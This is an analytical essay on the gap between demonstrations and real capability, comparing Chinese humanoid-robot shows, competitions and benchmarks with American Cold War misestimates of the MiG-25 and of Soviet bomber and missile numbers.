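All of this concerns reliability at one rehearsed routine. Unitree described the performance as "fully autonomous", which may well be true, but an autonomous robot can still have very little to decide. The makers knew the floor, the music, the props and where the children would stand. The robots did not have to recognise an unfamiliar object or work out what to do if a table was missing. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis called the robots "more lean, fluid and capable" than the year before, and added that their uses widen as they approach human dexterity. He is right about the improvement, but dexterity depends mostly on the hands, which the routine hardly tested.

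Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, acknowledged this limit in Xinhua's *Beyond new records, China's humanoid robots better integrate into life* (2026). He said robots "need to be retrained" when they get a new assignment, and he called their limited ability to generalise the industry's biggest bottleneck. The admission is credible because his company gains from optimism about robots.

People who own the robots agree with him. *Chinese robots have captivated the world* (2026), a CNN report, follows Ai Lin, a livestreamer in Hangzhou who saw the 2025 gala, bought a humanoid for $30,000 and began hiring it out. He now calls the machines "basically oversized toys" because they cannot operate on their own. One large rental platform sends a human operator with each robot. Owners like Ai are useful witnesses because they use the robots every day in places the maker did not choose. But many of them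 bought their machines in 2025, and a robot from that year is weak evidence of what the best laboratories had in 2026.

A better test of generalisation would keep practice separate from scoring. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes one, in which a language model controls a simulated Unitree G1. The model practises each task five times and may keep only its own notes and code. The testers then score it in ten new scenes, with a different room, lighting and task details.

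### Races, chores and a broken leg

Beijing's World Humanoid Robot Games are closer to a measurement than the gala is, because the organisers publish results. The Diplomat's *From Spectacle to Substance* reports that at the first games, in August 2025, remote operators controlled the boxing robots and people ran behind the sprinters to keep them upright. It concludes that the robots could run fast but could not see.

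A year later the robots were much faster. People's Daily Online's *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026) gives these records for the two years:

| Event | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 21.50 s | 8.64 s |
| 400 metres | 1 min 28.03 s | 38.15 s |
| 1,500 metres | 6 min 34.40 s | 2 min 21.64 s |
| Standing high jump | 0.96 m | 3.40 m |
| Standing long jump | 1.25 m | 4.83 m |

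The 100-metre figure for 2025 is doubtful. Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) puts the best time at the first games at over 12 seconds, which would make the gain much smaller. But the robots ran both of the longer races more than twice as fast as the year before, which supports the bigger estimate. The high jump went up by half a metre during the 2026 games, from 2.88 metres at the opening ceremony.

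A record still measures the best run, so it has its own selection effect. At the opening ceremony, a robot ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's world record. It lost its balance and crashed hard just after the finish, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026). The time was real, but the robot would have needed repairs before anyone could use it again.

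The results also give a rough idea of how much harder it is for a robot to deal with its surroundings than to run. *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports that the winner of the 400-metre obstacle race took 4 minutes 11.44 seconds. That is 6.6 times the winning time on the flat. People's Daily Online gives the same time for the 4 × 100-metre relay, so one of the reports is probably wrong. Whichever is right, either obstacles or passing a baton made the robots several times slower over the same total distance. Only one team finished the relay.

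According to Xinhua, autonomous navigation had also replaced manual control in most events, though robots still fell and collided. The strongest evidence of progress comes from the household, restaurant and shop contests. In the household event, a robot had to pick things up off the floor, put a wallet in its place, and wash, hang and fold clothes over about half an hour. At some point a parcel arrived at the door, and the robot had to stop, fetch it and resume its work.

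Teams could use a remote operator in these contests, but the organisers halved the score of any team that did. Most teams accepted the penalty, according to 北青网's *全自主参赛拿下三项金牌，具身智能从赛场测试迈向真实场景应用* (2026), an admiring report on a Beijing news site. A team that wants the highest score should use an operator only if it expects the robot to earn less than half as many points alone as it would with an operator, before the penalty. Most of the teams, who knew their machines better than any spectator could, apparently expected that.

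Galbot, a Chinese company, entered all three contests without operators and won them all. In the household event it beat 15 other teams with a nearly perfect score. To check for cheating, the organisers then made teams repeat skills, allowing up to five attempts, and Galbot's robot passed on its first. The repeat is better evidence of reliability than the victory, because the winner among 16 teams has usually had some luck, and luck does not carry over to another run. An analyst who had concluded from the gala that Chinese robots could only dance should have revised that opinion in August.

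On 21 October 2026, Unitree released a video of a new humanoid, the H2-X, kicking in a car door, lifting the front of a vehicle and doing a flip after jumping from a platform about 4 metres high. The next day the robot attempted a side flip at a conference in Hangzhou and lost part of a leg, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026).

For an analyst undecided between a 90% robot and a 20% robot, the live failure would matter far more than the polished video. With the figures above, the video raises her probability that it is the 90% robot from 50% to 50.3%, and the fall then lowers it to about 11%. That number is only a rough guide. The H2-X was a prototype, the side flip was a different stunt from those in the video, and even the 90% robot fails one time in ten. Investors seem to have paid more attention to other things, since Unitree's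 shares rose 20% the following day.

Videos of failures are selective too. The 2026 games included 1,301 matches. If a robot had fallen in only 5% of them, there would still have been about 65 falls, enough for a video that makes the whole industry look ridiculous. Judging Chinese robotics from such a video is the same mistake as judging it from the gala.

### Household and factory work

A widely repeated statistic about the gap between demonstrations and real work compares success rates from two simulations. Robots reached 89.4% on RLBench, a set of 18 short tasks such as stacking objects, and 12.4% in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, where tasks are long and take place in a simulated house. Robert Ambrose, a former head of robotics at NASA, wrote in *Former NASA Robotics Chief* (2026) that robots with success rates of nearly 90% in controlled simulations manage just 12% of real household tasks.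 He took the figures from Stanford HAI, whose summary also describes the tasks as "real", although the chapter itself explains that both figures come from simulations.

So the figures mostly reflect the difference between short and long tasks, not the difference between simulation and reality. If a robot completes each step of a job with probability 0.894, it will complete 19 such steps in a row only about 12% of the time, since 0.894¹⁹ ≈ 0.12. This explains how a robot that looks nearly perfect in a ten-second film can be nearly useless at tidying a house. The calculation is only an illustration, because the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

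The 12% figure is also out of date. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the runner-up in the 2026 challenge completed 41.2% of its runs on the official private test set. The new contest had twice as many tasks and a tighter time limit (1.5 times the average human time, down from twice), so the real improvement was probably larger than the rise from 12% to 41.2%.

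*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) offers a more controlled comparison, because the same team won in 2025. The team's score on the 50 tasks used in both years rose from 0.260 to 0.371. This score gives partial credit, so a robot that puts away three of four plates gets 0.75. The team still finished ninth in 2026, which shows how quickly the other teams had improved.

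The team also let GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, control the robot on 14 tasks. The model scored 0.639 on average, compared with 0.108 for the team's own specially trained software. This gain is large, but it partly reflects how the tasks were selected. Larchenko and colleagues disclose that they chose those 14 because GPT-6 Astra had done better on them in earlier trials. A different group tried the same model once on each of the 100 tasks and completed 37%, according to He and colleagues. Preparation and execution took more than 400 minutes per task on average, compared with about six minutes for human demonstrators.

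Measurements of physical robots are scarcer, and most come from the companies that make them. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research group Epoch AI, collected what was available in February 2026:

| Task | Success | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied goods in a warehouse | Over 99% | In commercial use, in a space designed around the robot |
| Folding napkins (DYNA Robotics) | 99.4% | More than 850 napkins in 24 hours, at about 60% of human speed |
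| Sorting parcels (Figure) | About 95% | One hour of uncut film, about four times slower than a worker |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts (Physical Intelligence) | 95% | 75% for harder items such as jeans |
| A set of difficult tasks including using a key (Physical Intelligence) | About 52% | About five times slower than a person with the key, and no test on other locks |

Figure's uncut, hour-long film of parcel sorting is much better evidence of reliability than the usual short clip, because it shows the failures and anyone can count them. The company could have filmed several hours and published the best one, but it would have gained little, because results averaged over an hour vary much less than single attempts.

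Rivière and Denain warn against assuming that a robot can handle new objects or places unless its makers have demonstrated it. Most of the tasks in their survey lacked such evidence. Laundry was an exception, because one of Physical Intelligence's models could fold 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home.

UBTech admits that its Walker S2 is at most half as efficient as a human worker. The company aims to reach 80% by 2027, according to MERICS. The current figure is believable because it is low and comes from a firm trying to sell the robot, but the target is only a plan. The robot could still be useful at half a person's efficiency. If that means half the output per hour, a robot that changes its own batteries and works 20 hours a day would do as much as a person does in 10. That assumes it keeps running without help, which the efficiency figure does not show.

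### The MiG-25

American analysts faced the same problem with a Soviet aircraft they could not inspect. In July 1967 the Soviet Union displayed a large new twin-engined jet at an air show at Domodedovo, near Moscow. NATO called it Foxbat, and it became known as the MiG-25. Soviet pilots set official speed and altitude records in it. One flight, in 1977, reached 37,650 metres, which is still the record for a jet according to *MiG-25 Foxbat* (2026), an article by MiGFlug, a company that sells flights in military aircraft.

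The performance was real, but a record attempt is a curated demonstration in which the crew can choose the weather, carry little fuel and leave the weapons behind. It shows how fast or high the aircraft can go once, but little about how far it can fly with missiles on board, how tightly it turns or what its radar can detect.

Western observers inferred the rest and came to fear a titanium "super-fighter" that could fly at three times the speed of sound and outclass any other aircraft, according to 19FortyFive's *A Russian Pilot Defected with Mach 2.83 MiG-25 Foxbat Fighter*. Their reasoning was sensible. At such speeds, friction with the air heats an aircraft until ordinary aluminium weakens, so the designers had probably used titanium, which is strong and light. A light aircraft with big engines and a big wing should turn very well.

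On 6 September 1976 a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, flew his MiG-25 to Hakodate in northern Japan and asked for asylum in the United States. American experts examined the aircraft for three weeks and found that its designers had solved the heating problem mostly with steel. MiGFlug gives the composition as 80% nickel steel, 11% aluminium and only 9% titanium. This made the aircraft so heavy that it needed the big wing just to carry its own weight.

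TIME's *Intelligence bonanza or bust*, written the month after Belenko landed, reports the other disappointments. The aircraft's maximum range was 1,200 miles, against 2,100 for the American F-4 Phantom. Its radar and targeting electronics were obsolescent. It had rust, and one expert said of its riveted patches that "a country tinker had gone to work patching up a pot". But the two engines were as advanced as anything General Electric or Rolls-Royce made, and the experts admired the Soviet forging techniques.

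The analysts were right about the engines, which the record flights had tested, but wrong about agility and materials, which they had not. The speed also needed qualification, because observers had recorded a MiG-25 at Mach 3.2 but pilots were under orders not to exceed its normal operating limit of Mach 2.83.

According to TIME, the Soviets designed the MiG-25 to shoot down the B-70, a fast, high-flying American bomber that never entered service. That job requires speed, height and a powerful radar but hardly any turning, so the MiG-25 was not a failed super-fighter. Western observers misjudged it partly because they treated an interceptor as a dogfighter.

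The MiG-25's display at Domodedovo in 1967 came too late to start the F-15 programme, but early enough to affect what the US Air Force asked for and how urgently it asked. The Air Force had begun work on a new fighter in 1965, and its experience of air combat over Vietnam was an important reason. It asked companies for final designs in 1968 and chose McDonnell Douglas's in December 1969, and the F-15 entered service in the 1970s. These dates don't support MiGFlug's claim that the Americans designed the F-15 specifically to counter the MiG-25, although that is the best-known story about the Soviet aircraft.

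There is better evidence that the MiG-25 was used to argue for more spending on American fighters. TIME noted in 1976 that the "once legendary" aircraft was no longer such a strong argument for that spending, which implies that it had been one before. National Security Journal's *A Russian Pilot Defected With a Mach 2.83 MiG-25 Foxbat Fighter Jet* argues that the inspection vindicated parts of American fighter planning, including the F-15. The inspection did suggest that the F-15 would beat the MiG-25 in a turning fight, but it did not show that the United States had needed so capable an aircraft. If anything, the discovery that the threat was smaller than believed suggests that it had not.

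The United States stopped sending aircraft over the Soviet Union in 1960, after the Soviets shot down a U-2 spy plane. The MiG-25 therefore cannot have been the original reason the SR-71, another American spy plane, stayed out of Soviet airspace. HistoryNet repeats the popular claim that the MiG-25 kept the SR-71 out for several years. The MiG-25 may have made resuming the flights less attractive.

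After the inspection, some Americans made the opposite error. Robert Carr, a Democratic congressman, said the aircraft called into "serious question" the Pentagon's claims of growing Soviet military strength. He was generalising from one worn, early example of one type. TIME pointed out that Belenko's aircraft was vastly inferior to the reconnaissance version, which the United States had tracked over much longer distances in the Middle East. Belenko had also arrived without the four missiles the aircraft normally carried, which the experts needed to calculate its real fighting power.

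The inspection was not expected to answer every intelligence question, because some required detailed testing and laboratory work that nobody planned to do, according to a declassified 1976 document at the Ford Presidential Library. The findings also soon became outdated. The Soviets knew what the Americans had learned and responded by improving the radar and weapons, according to The National Interest's *Russian Pilot Defected with MiG-25 Foxbat Fighter Jet* (2024). An analyst who still relied on the Hakodate aircraft a few years later would have underestimated the fleet.

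### When the machine is better than its display

A live show can make a machine look less capable than it is. If 15 robots have to perform without a mistake in front of a national audience, their makers will leave out any move that a robot gets right only half the time. The routine is then a fair guide to what the robots can do reliably, but it doesn't show the moves that work half the time in the laboratory and may be reliable within a year.

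Makers may also publish less than they have because a deadline arrives. Larchenko and colleagues' public entry in the BEHAVIOR Challenge included only part of their results with GPT-6 Astra, and it scored 0.446. Their own figures imply a score of about 0.47 with all 14 tasks included. The difference is small, and outsiders know about it only because the team reported it. A government or company with something to hide would not report such a difference, so an analyst should treat the best published result as a minimum for what its maker can do at least once, and look for separate evidence of how much more it can do.

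## Estimate how many the rival has: the bomber gap and the missile gap

A single public flight of an excellent bomber doesn't show whether a country has two of them or two hundred. In the 1950s, American intelligence agencies twice tried to infer how many weapons the Soviet Union had from the fact that it had a working one, first with bombers and then with missiles. They judged the weapons themselves fairly well but got the numbers badly wrong.

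### From one machine to a force

To estimate a rival's force, an analyst takes the number of machines already built, adds monthly output multiplied by the number of months, and subtracts losses and retirements. She then checks which of the things the machines need is in shortest supply, because that limits how many can be used. Suppose a country makes ten missiles a month but finishes only two launch pads and trains only four crews in that time. After a year it has 120 missiles and crews for 48, but only 24 can be ready to fire because it has only 24 launch pads.

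The bottleneck in deploying a weapon is often easier to observe than the weapon itself. A missile can be hidden in a shed, but a 1950s launch site needed large fuel and support facilities that took years to build, and aircraft could photograph them during construction.

Even a perfect calculation of this kind gives only the number the rival could build. The number it actually builds depends on its leaders, who may want to spend the money on something else or wait for a better model. They may not have decided yet, and photographs can't show what they have decided. Analysts who know a rival's factories but not its plans are tempted to assume that the factories will run at full capacity.

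### Ten bombers over Moscow

In April 1955 Western observers in Moscow saw as many as ten of the Soviet Union's new four-engined jet bombers, which NATO called Bisons, flying together in rehearsals for the May Day parade. The 1954 parade had included one. The National Security Archive's *NSC Briefing* (1955), a paper prepared for the National Security Council on 27 April, sets out what the US Air Force inferred from this.

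Until then the agencies had expected full production to begin in the third quarter of 1955, with 50 bombers in service by mid-1957. The Air Force reasoned that if ten were flying at once, at least 17 must exist, and that the factory must have started in August 1954 to build that many by April. The Air Force then projected 55 bombers by the end of 1955 and, with output rising to 13 a month, 247 by the end of 1957.

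Most of that growth came from assumptions. Ten bombers in the nine months from August 1954 is about 1.1 a month, and at that rate the Soviets would have had about 46 by the end of 1957. Counting 17 instead of ten raises the figure to about 77. The other 170 bombers in the estimate came from the Air Force's assumption that the factory would speed up.

The organisers called off the May Day air show because of bad weather, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. In July the Soviets held their Aviation Day display at Tushino, near Moscow. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, "what appear to have been the same 10 aircraft" flew round the reviewing stand in different formations, so spectators thought they had seen at least 20. Allowing for aircraft under repair, analysts could then assume a fleet of up to 40.

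Other writers tell it differently. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012), says the same ten aircraft passed six times and the Americans counted 60. In another popular version, ten bombers flew past, turned round out of sight and came back with eight more, for an apparent total of 28. The CIA's history is tentative, relies on a later book for the detail, and places the Bisons at Aviation Day on one page and at May Day on the next.

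The Soviets may well have flown some bombers past twice. Analysts had reason to be wary, because a CIA brief of 15 June, *Soviet Aviation Show Off Plans* (1955), had noted a "surprising new policy" of seeking international publicity for Soviet aircraft. But the trick cannot have started the scare, because the Air Force made its projection of 247 in April, three months before Aviation Day, from an apparently honest sighting of ten aircraft. Assuming faster production also more than tripled the estimate, while doubling the number seen would only have doubled it.

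### Why the bomber estimates kept rising

The US intelligence agencies recorded their joint judgements in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs). In an NIE of March 1956, reproduced in the CIA's history, the agencies said they had too little evidence to project the Soviet force from current production, so they also relied on "judgments of how Soviet leaders may assess their future requirements". They judged that Soviet leaders would consider it essential to be able to attack American nuclear forces and would have to rely mainly on aircraft until 1959. They therefore expected the Soviet Union to put a substantial effort into long-range bombers.

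Each step in the argument is reasonable, but the conclusion is what an American planner would have done in Moscow's position. The drafters acknowledged that they could not say with confidence that the Soviet Union would have these forces, and they listed the possibility that it would concentrate on missiles instead, as it had done by the late 1950s.

The Americans had similar trouble with a second bomber, the turboprop Tu-95 or Bear, which also appeared in the April rehearsals. According to the NSC briefing, the agencies were "at a loss to explain" why the Soviets would build it, since a tanker to refuel the jet bombers seemed more urgent. The Bear became the mainstay of the Soviet heavy bomber force for the rest of the Cold War.

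Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a study of the CIA's record, reports that the estimates of 1955 to 1957 projected 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers. The Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers. The tanker estimates were even further off, since in 1954 the agencies expected 850 by 1959 and the Soviets acquired no more than about 70.

Politicians used the projections before anyone could test them. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former secretary of the Air Force, held three months of hearings in 1956. The hearings concluded that the Soviets already had more B-52-class bombers than the United States. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, testified that the Soviets would be stronger "from 1958 on".

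The first good evidence came that July, when the U-2 spy plane, which flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, photographed nine long-range bomber bases. The photographs showed no Bisons at any of them, although the Air Force had claimed almost 100 existed. The CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* says this ended the controversy and allowed the White House to refuse the Air Force's requests for extra B-52s.

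The controversy did not end with those flights. John Eisenhower, the president's son and a White House aide, later compared two successive NIEs in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. The 1957 NIE, written after the flights, still forecast 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers for 1960. The 1958 NIE cut the forecast to 100 to 200.

Secrecy partly explains the delay. The CIA's Office of Security kept the photographs in a locked room and cleared so few people to see them that many analysts worked without them. When the CIA began giving Congress lower production figures in November 1956, it could not say where they came from, and some members suspected the White House of ordering the reduction to save money. Also, although the photographs showed how few bombers the Soviets had in 1956, an analyst who believed the Soviets needed hundreds could still expect them to build that many by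 1960.

### The missile forecasts

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States in about half an hour, and in the 1950s nothing could stop one. The NIEs issued between October 1954 and March 1957 forecast the first operational Soviet ICBMs for 1960 or 1961, which Garthoff calls fairly accurate.

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, known in the West as the SS-6. On 4 October the same type of rocket launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A special US National Intelligence Estimate that December concluded that the Soviet programme had an extremely high priority and might be a crash effort. It forecast 100 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961.

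Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged these fears. On 5 February 1959 he said that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. He also boasted that its factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power.

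A leader with many missiles might have made the same boasts, so the boasts were weak evidence of how many there were, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Some American analysts still treated them as evidence. *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, records that in a June 1959 paper Roland Inlow and Edward Proctor, two of the agency's leading missile analysts, accepted the claim of mass production as fact.

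The test record was better evidence. In November 1958 the Hyland panel, a group of American missile engineers and officers who advised the CIA, counted ten Soviet ICBM tests and expected 20 to 30 more by the following July, but the Soviets carried out only 15. After reviewing the launches in August 1959, the panel concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace and was not a crash effort. It still thought the Soviets could have as many as 400 to 500 missiles operational by late 1962.

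The NIE that followed in February 1960 was the first to count missiles on launchers, which was the right measure because launchers were the bottleneck. But nobody had seen an operational launcher outside the test range. The drafters based the low end of their forecast on the output of one factory and the high end on the output of two. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, which prints the text, shows that every agency, including the Air Force, thought the Soviets were unlikely to have more than 200 missiles on launchers in mid-1961, when they actually had four.

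The table compares the main forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviets turned out to have. The December 1957 forecasts and the 1965 count come from Garthoff, and most of the rest come from Parkinson and Potter.

| Date of estimate | Forecast for | Agreed figure, or the CIA director's | Air Force figure | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1959 | 100 | – | 0 |
| December 1957 | Mid-1961 | Up to 500 | – | 4 |
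| February 1960 | Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 91 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 91 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1965 | – | 1,150 | 209 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 | – | Fewer than 10 |

The actual figures are reconstructions. The Arms Control Association gives two ICBMs at the end of 1960 and the CIA's later analysis gives four, but the difference hardly matters compared with a forecast of 140 to 200.

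The National Intelligence Estimate of February 1960 was more accurate for mid-1963 than for mid-1961, although forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they go. Its figure for the Soviet missile force was about 40 times too high for mid-1961 but only about four times too high for mid-1963, because by then the Soviets had begun to deploy newer missiles. In June 1961 the agencies also overestimated the current force, putting it at 50 to 100 when it was four.

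The agencies had expected the Soviets to deploy the SS-6 widely because they kept testing it. It was a good rocket but an impractical weapon, because it was huge and burned a very cold liquid fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. The CIA later concluded that in 1958 the Soviets had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better missile. A long pause in testing in 1958 and 1959 was a clue to that decision, but at the time theCIA, the Army and the Navy took it as a sign of unsolved problems, while the Air Force argued that the Soviets had no problems and were already deploying the missile.

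### What the U-2 could not exclude

By February 1960 American intelligence had not identified any operational Soviet ICBM sites. A working group then examined about 95 suspected locations, many from a list that the Air Force had kept largely to itself. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, and classed four as possible and 12 as undetermined. It considered the rest doubtful or ruled them out.

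The Air Force replied that the missiles could be somewhere the U-2 had not photographed. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, describes how Air Force analysts could always give this reply, so each new set of photographs failed to settle the dispute. In the CIA study *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird call this the problem of proving a negative. The U-2 flew over the Soviet Union only 24 times, and President Eisenhower stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy because of Soviet protests. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two of the suspected sites, and the flights ended for good.

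The CIA's estimators concluded from this that they could not take a lack of firm evidence of deployment to mean that no missiles had been deployed, according to a 1968 talking paper in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). That is correct as a warning against certainty, but finding nothing is still evidence against deployment, and it is stronger the more there would have been to find if missiles had been deployed.

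Suppose the photographs covered a quarter of the places where a missile base could be. If the Soviets had ten bases scattered at random, the chance that the photographs missed them all would be 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. If they had no bases, finding none would be certain, and so about 18 times as likely as if they had ten. With only two bases, the chance of missing both would be 56%, and the ratio would fall to 1.8. Incomplete photographs could therefore be strong evidence against hundreds of missiles but still leave quite possible a small force, which the Soviets did have.

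The calculation assumes that the bases were scattered at random and that analysts would recognise one. The Soviets could have built them where the U-2 did not fly, and a half-built base is easy to mistake for something else. Evidence other than photographs was missing too. Using American experience, Inlow calculated that 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and numerous factories. Parkinson and Potter write that the lack of any trace of such an effort "could not be explained away". The agencies should have lowered their estimates further for this reason, even before they had better cameras.

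### Satellites, an explosion and a colonel

In August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from Corona, a secret programme of satellites that photographed the Soviet Union and dropped the film back to Earth. That first successful mission produced more usable coverage than all the U-2 flights together, although the pictures were much less sharp. A second mission in December photographed an ICBM site for the first time. Unlike a spy plane, a satellite could cover the whole country repeatedly, so the unexamined area began to shrink.

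Another clue came on 25 October 1960, when Moscow Radio reported that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash. American analysts found that an unusual number of aircraft had flown to the Tyuratam area from that day on, although the range carried out no tests for three months. Secret sources later told of an explosion that had killed or injured hundreds of people. The analysts gradually worked out that a new type of missile had blown up before its first flight, and launches in February and March 1961 confirmed that this missile, the SS-7, existed. It could be kept fuelled and needed far fewer support facilities, which gave the Soviets a good reason not to build many SS-6s.

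Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, offered his services to the Americans and British in 1960 and first met their officers in April 1961. He told them that Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a huge ICBM force when the programme was practically nonexistent. He also warned that the Soviet Union would have many missiles in time, because the state could direct the whole economy towards building them.

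An agent may repeat gossip or lies fed to him by his own government, and the CIA did not revise its figures on Penkovsky's word alone. His report mattered because it agreed with evidence from other sources. In June and July 1961, Corona satellite photographs revealed two ICBM complexes and showed that many suspected sites were not ICBM complexes. The Hyland panel met again in early September and concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 operational launch pads.

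The NIE of 21 September 1961 put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers and projected little increase in the following months. Three months earlier, the agencies had estimated 50 to 100. On 25 September the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to publicise the missile gap, reported the new estimate's main finding in *The Washington Post*.

### Why the estimates ran high

The agencies had very little evidence about numbers. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the NIEs, was unusually frank about this in a briefing note of February 1961. His staff felt confident about the missile's range, accuracy and warhead because radar and other equipment had tracked the test flights. But the evidence on production and deployment was so fragmentary that they would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave estimates anyway because the ICBM was the one threat for which the United States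 had no answer, and defence planners needed a figure.

Once they had to name a number, they leaned towards the worst plausible case. As Garthoff describes their reasoning, an underestimate could end in defeat, while an overestimate would only waste money on too much insurance. Buying insurance against a threat is sensible, but the buyer should do it openly, after reading an honest estimate. If an analyst quietly adds a safety margin and the general who reads her report adds another, the margins compound, and neither knows how large the total is.

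The armed services also had money at stake. The Air Force, which operated the American bombers and ICBMs, stood to gain most from belief in a large Soviet missile force, and it consistently gave the highest figures. The Army and the Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest. By August 1960 the agencies disagreed so much that their NIE carried 36 dissenting footnotes.

The Army and the Navy came closest to the truth, but that doesn't prove they were less biased, because a service that wants a low number will be close whenever the true number is low. The Air Force's analysts may also have believed their figures, and no agency's estimate for 1961 was low enough until Corona satellite photographs were available. Knowing who gained from each figure would have given a reader good reason to distrust the Air Force, but no way to work out that the true number was four.

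Alarm about Soviet missiles was politically useful in the 1960 presidential election. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, briefed John F. Kennedy, the Democratic candidate, in July. In Dulles's account, which Day quotes, Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, and Dulles told him to ask the Defense Department. In October, Kennedy said that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. He therefore knew something of the intelligence when he said this, contrary to a popular story. But the briefing did not rule out a missile gap, because the CIA's estimates were still far too high.

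His question shows how the perceived gap arose. The intelligence agencies estimated Soviet forces and left American forces to the Defense Department, so politicians and journalists compared the two themselves. They used the number of missiles the Soviets might build and the number the United States had firmly planned, and the first was bound to look large. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the secretary of defence, told Congress that the latest estimate dealt with what the Soviets would probably do, whereas earlier ones had dealt with what they could do. This was an improvement, but senators accused the administration of changing the basis of the estimates to make the gap disappear, and questioned Dulles about it for hours.

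In a 1968 talking paper for the director to use with a new administration, a CIA official argued that the estimates "contributed" to the missile-gap crisis but "did not cause it". The official blamed the crisis on the shock that the Soviet test and Sputnik gave everyone, including the estimators, and on public comparisons with American plans. The official also pointed out that the agencies never published their estimates.

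The paper is the CIA's defence of itself, but the dates partly support it. Before August 1957 the estimates were nearly right. In December, after one successful test series and two satellites, the agencies were influenced by the national mood and began to expect the first missiles about two years earlier than before. The test was important news about Soviet rocketry, but it was not evidence of how many missiles the Soviets had decided to build.

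The defence is weaker for 1960. By then the shock had faded, and the agencies knew that Soviet testing was slow and had found no launch sites. They still forecast 140 to 200 missiles, and held that view on election day, so critics of the administration could quote official estimates. If the agencies had written "probably fewer than 50" in the NIE, Kennedy would have found it much harder to argue that the country was falling behind.

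### What followed

The United States had its first operational ICBM in September 1959 and never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union. Bird and Bird write that after the Soviet successes of 1957, Washington started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Kennedy took office in January 1961 and expanded two of them, the Minuteman ICBM and the Polaris submarine missile. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen and 656 Polaris missiles.

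Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defence, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. But the missile gap can explain only part of the build-up. The administration already knew it was well ahead when it settled on 1,000 Minutemen in 1964, three years after the September 1961 estimate. Pressure from the Air Force and Congress must explain at least some of the rest.

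The Kennedy administration decided to say publicly that the missile gap did not exist. On 21 October 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the deputy secretary of defence, Roswell Gilpatric, told business leaders in Virginia that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet attack as the Soviets could do by striking first. Khrushchev knew from the speech that the Americans no longer believed his claims about Soviet missiles.

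The following year Khrushchev sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, and historians disagree about how far the collapse of his bluff led him to do so. In mid-1962 the Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers. It also had plenty of shorter-range missiles, but these could reach the United States only from nearby. The Soviets planned to put 40 launchers in Cuba, which would have roughly doubled the number of their land-based missiles that could hit American territory. This supports the view that Khrushchev wanted to quickly fix a weakness he could no longer hide.

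Khrushchev said he put missiles in Cuba mainly to defend the island. The United States had backed a failed invasion there in April 1961, and he had grounds to expect another. He also wrote in his memoirs that the missiles would have evened out the balance of power, which is compatible with the first motive. The Soviet shortage of ICBMs very probably contributed to his decision. It is much harder to tell whether Gilpatric's speech had a separate effect, because Khrushchev would have been short of missiles whether or not anyone had said so in public. If the speech did push him, then correcting an overestimate in public also carried a risk.

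### Counting humanoid robots

Anyone estimating how many humanoid robots China has must first decide what to count. Companies publish the value of their orders and the number of robots they ship. The number of robots that do useful work without human supervision matters most to an economy or an army, but is the hardest to find.

Orders are the easiest to inflate. In November 2025, five days after posting its disputed film of robots in a warehouse, UBTech (2025) announced that orders for its Walker humanoids had passed 800 million yuan (about $112 million) that year. The number of robots this represents depends on the price, which also covers software and services. It would be 2,000 robots at 400,000 yuan each, but only 1,000 at 800,000 yuan. One order, for a data-collection centre in the city of Zigong, made up 159 million yuan, a fifth of the total. Robots in such centres, often operated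 by people, produce recordings for training other robots rather than doing factory work.

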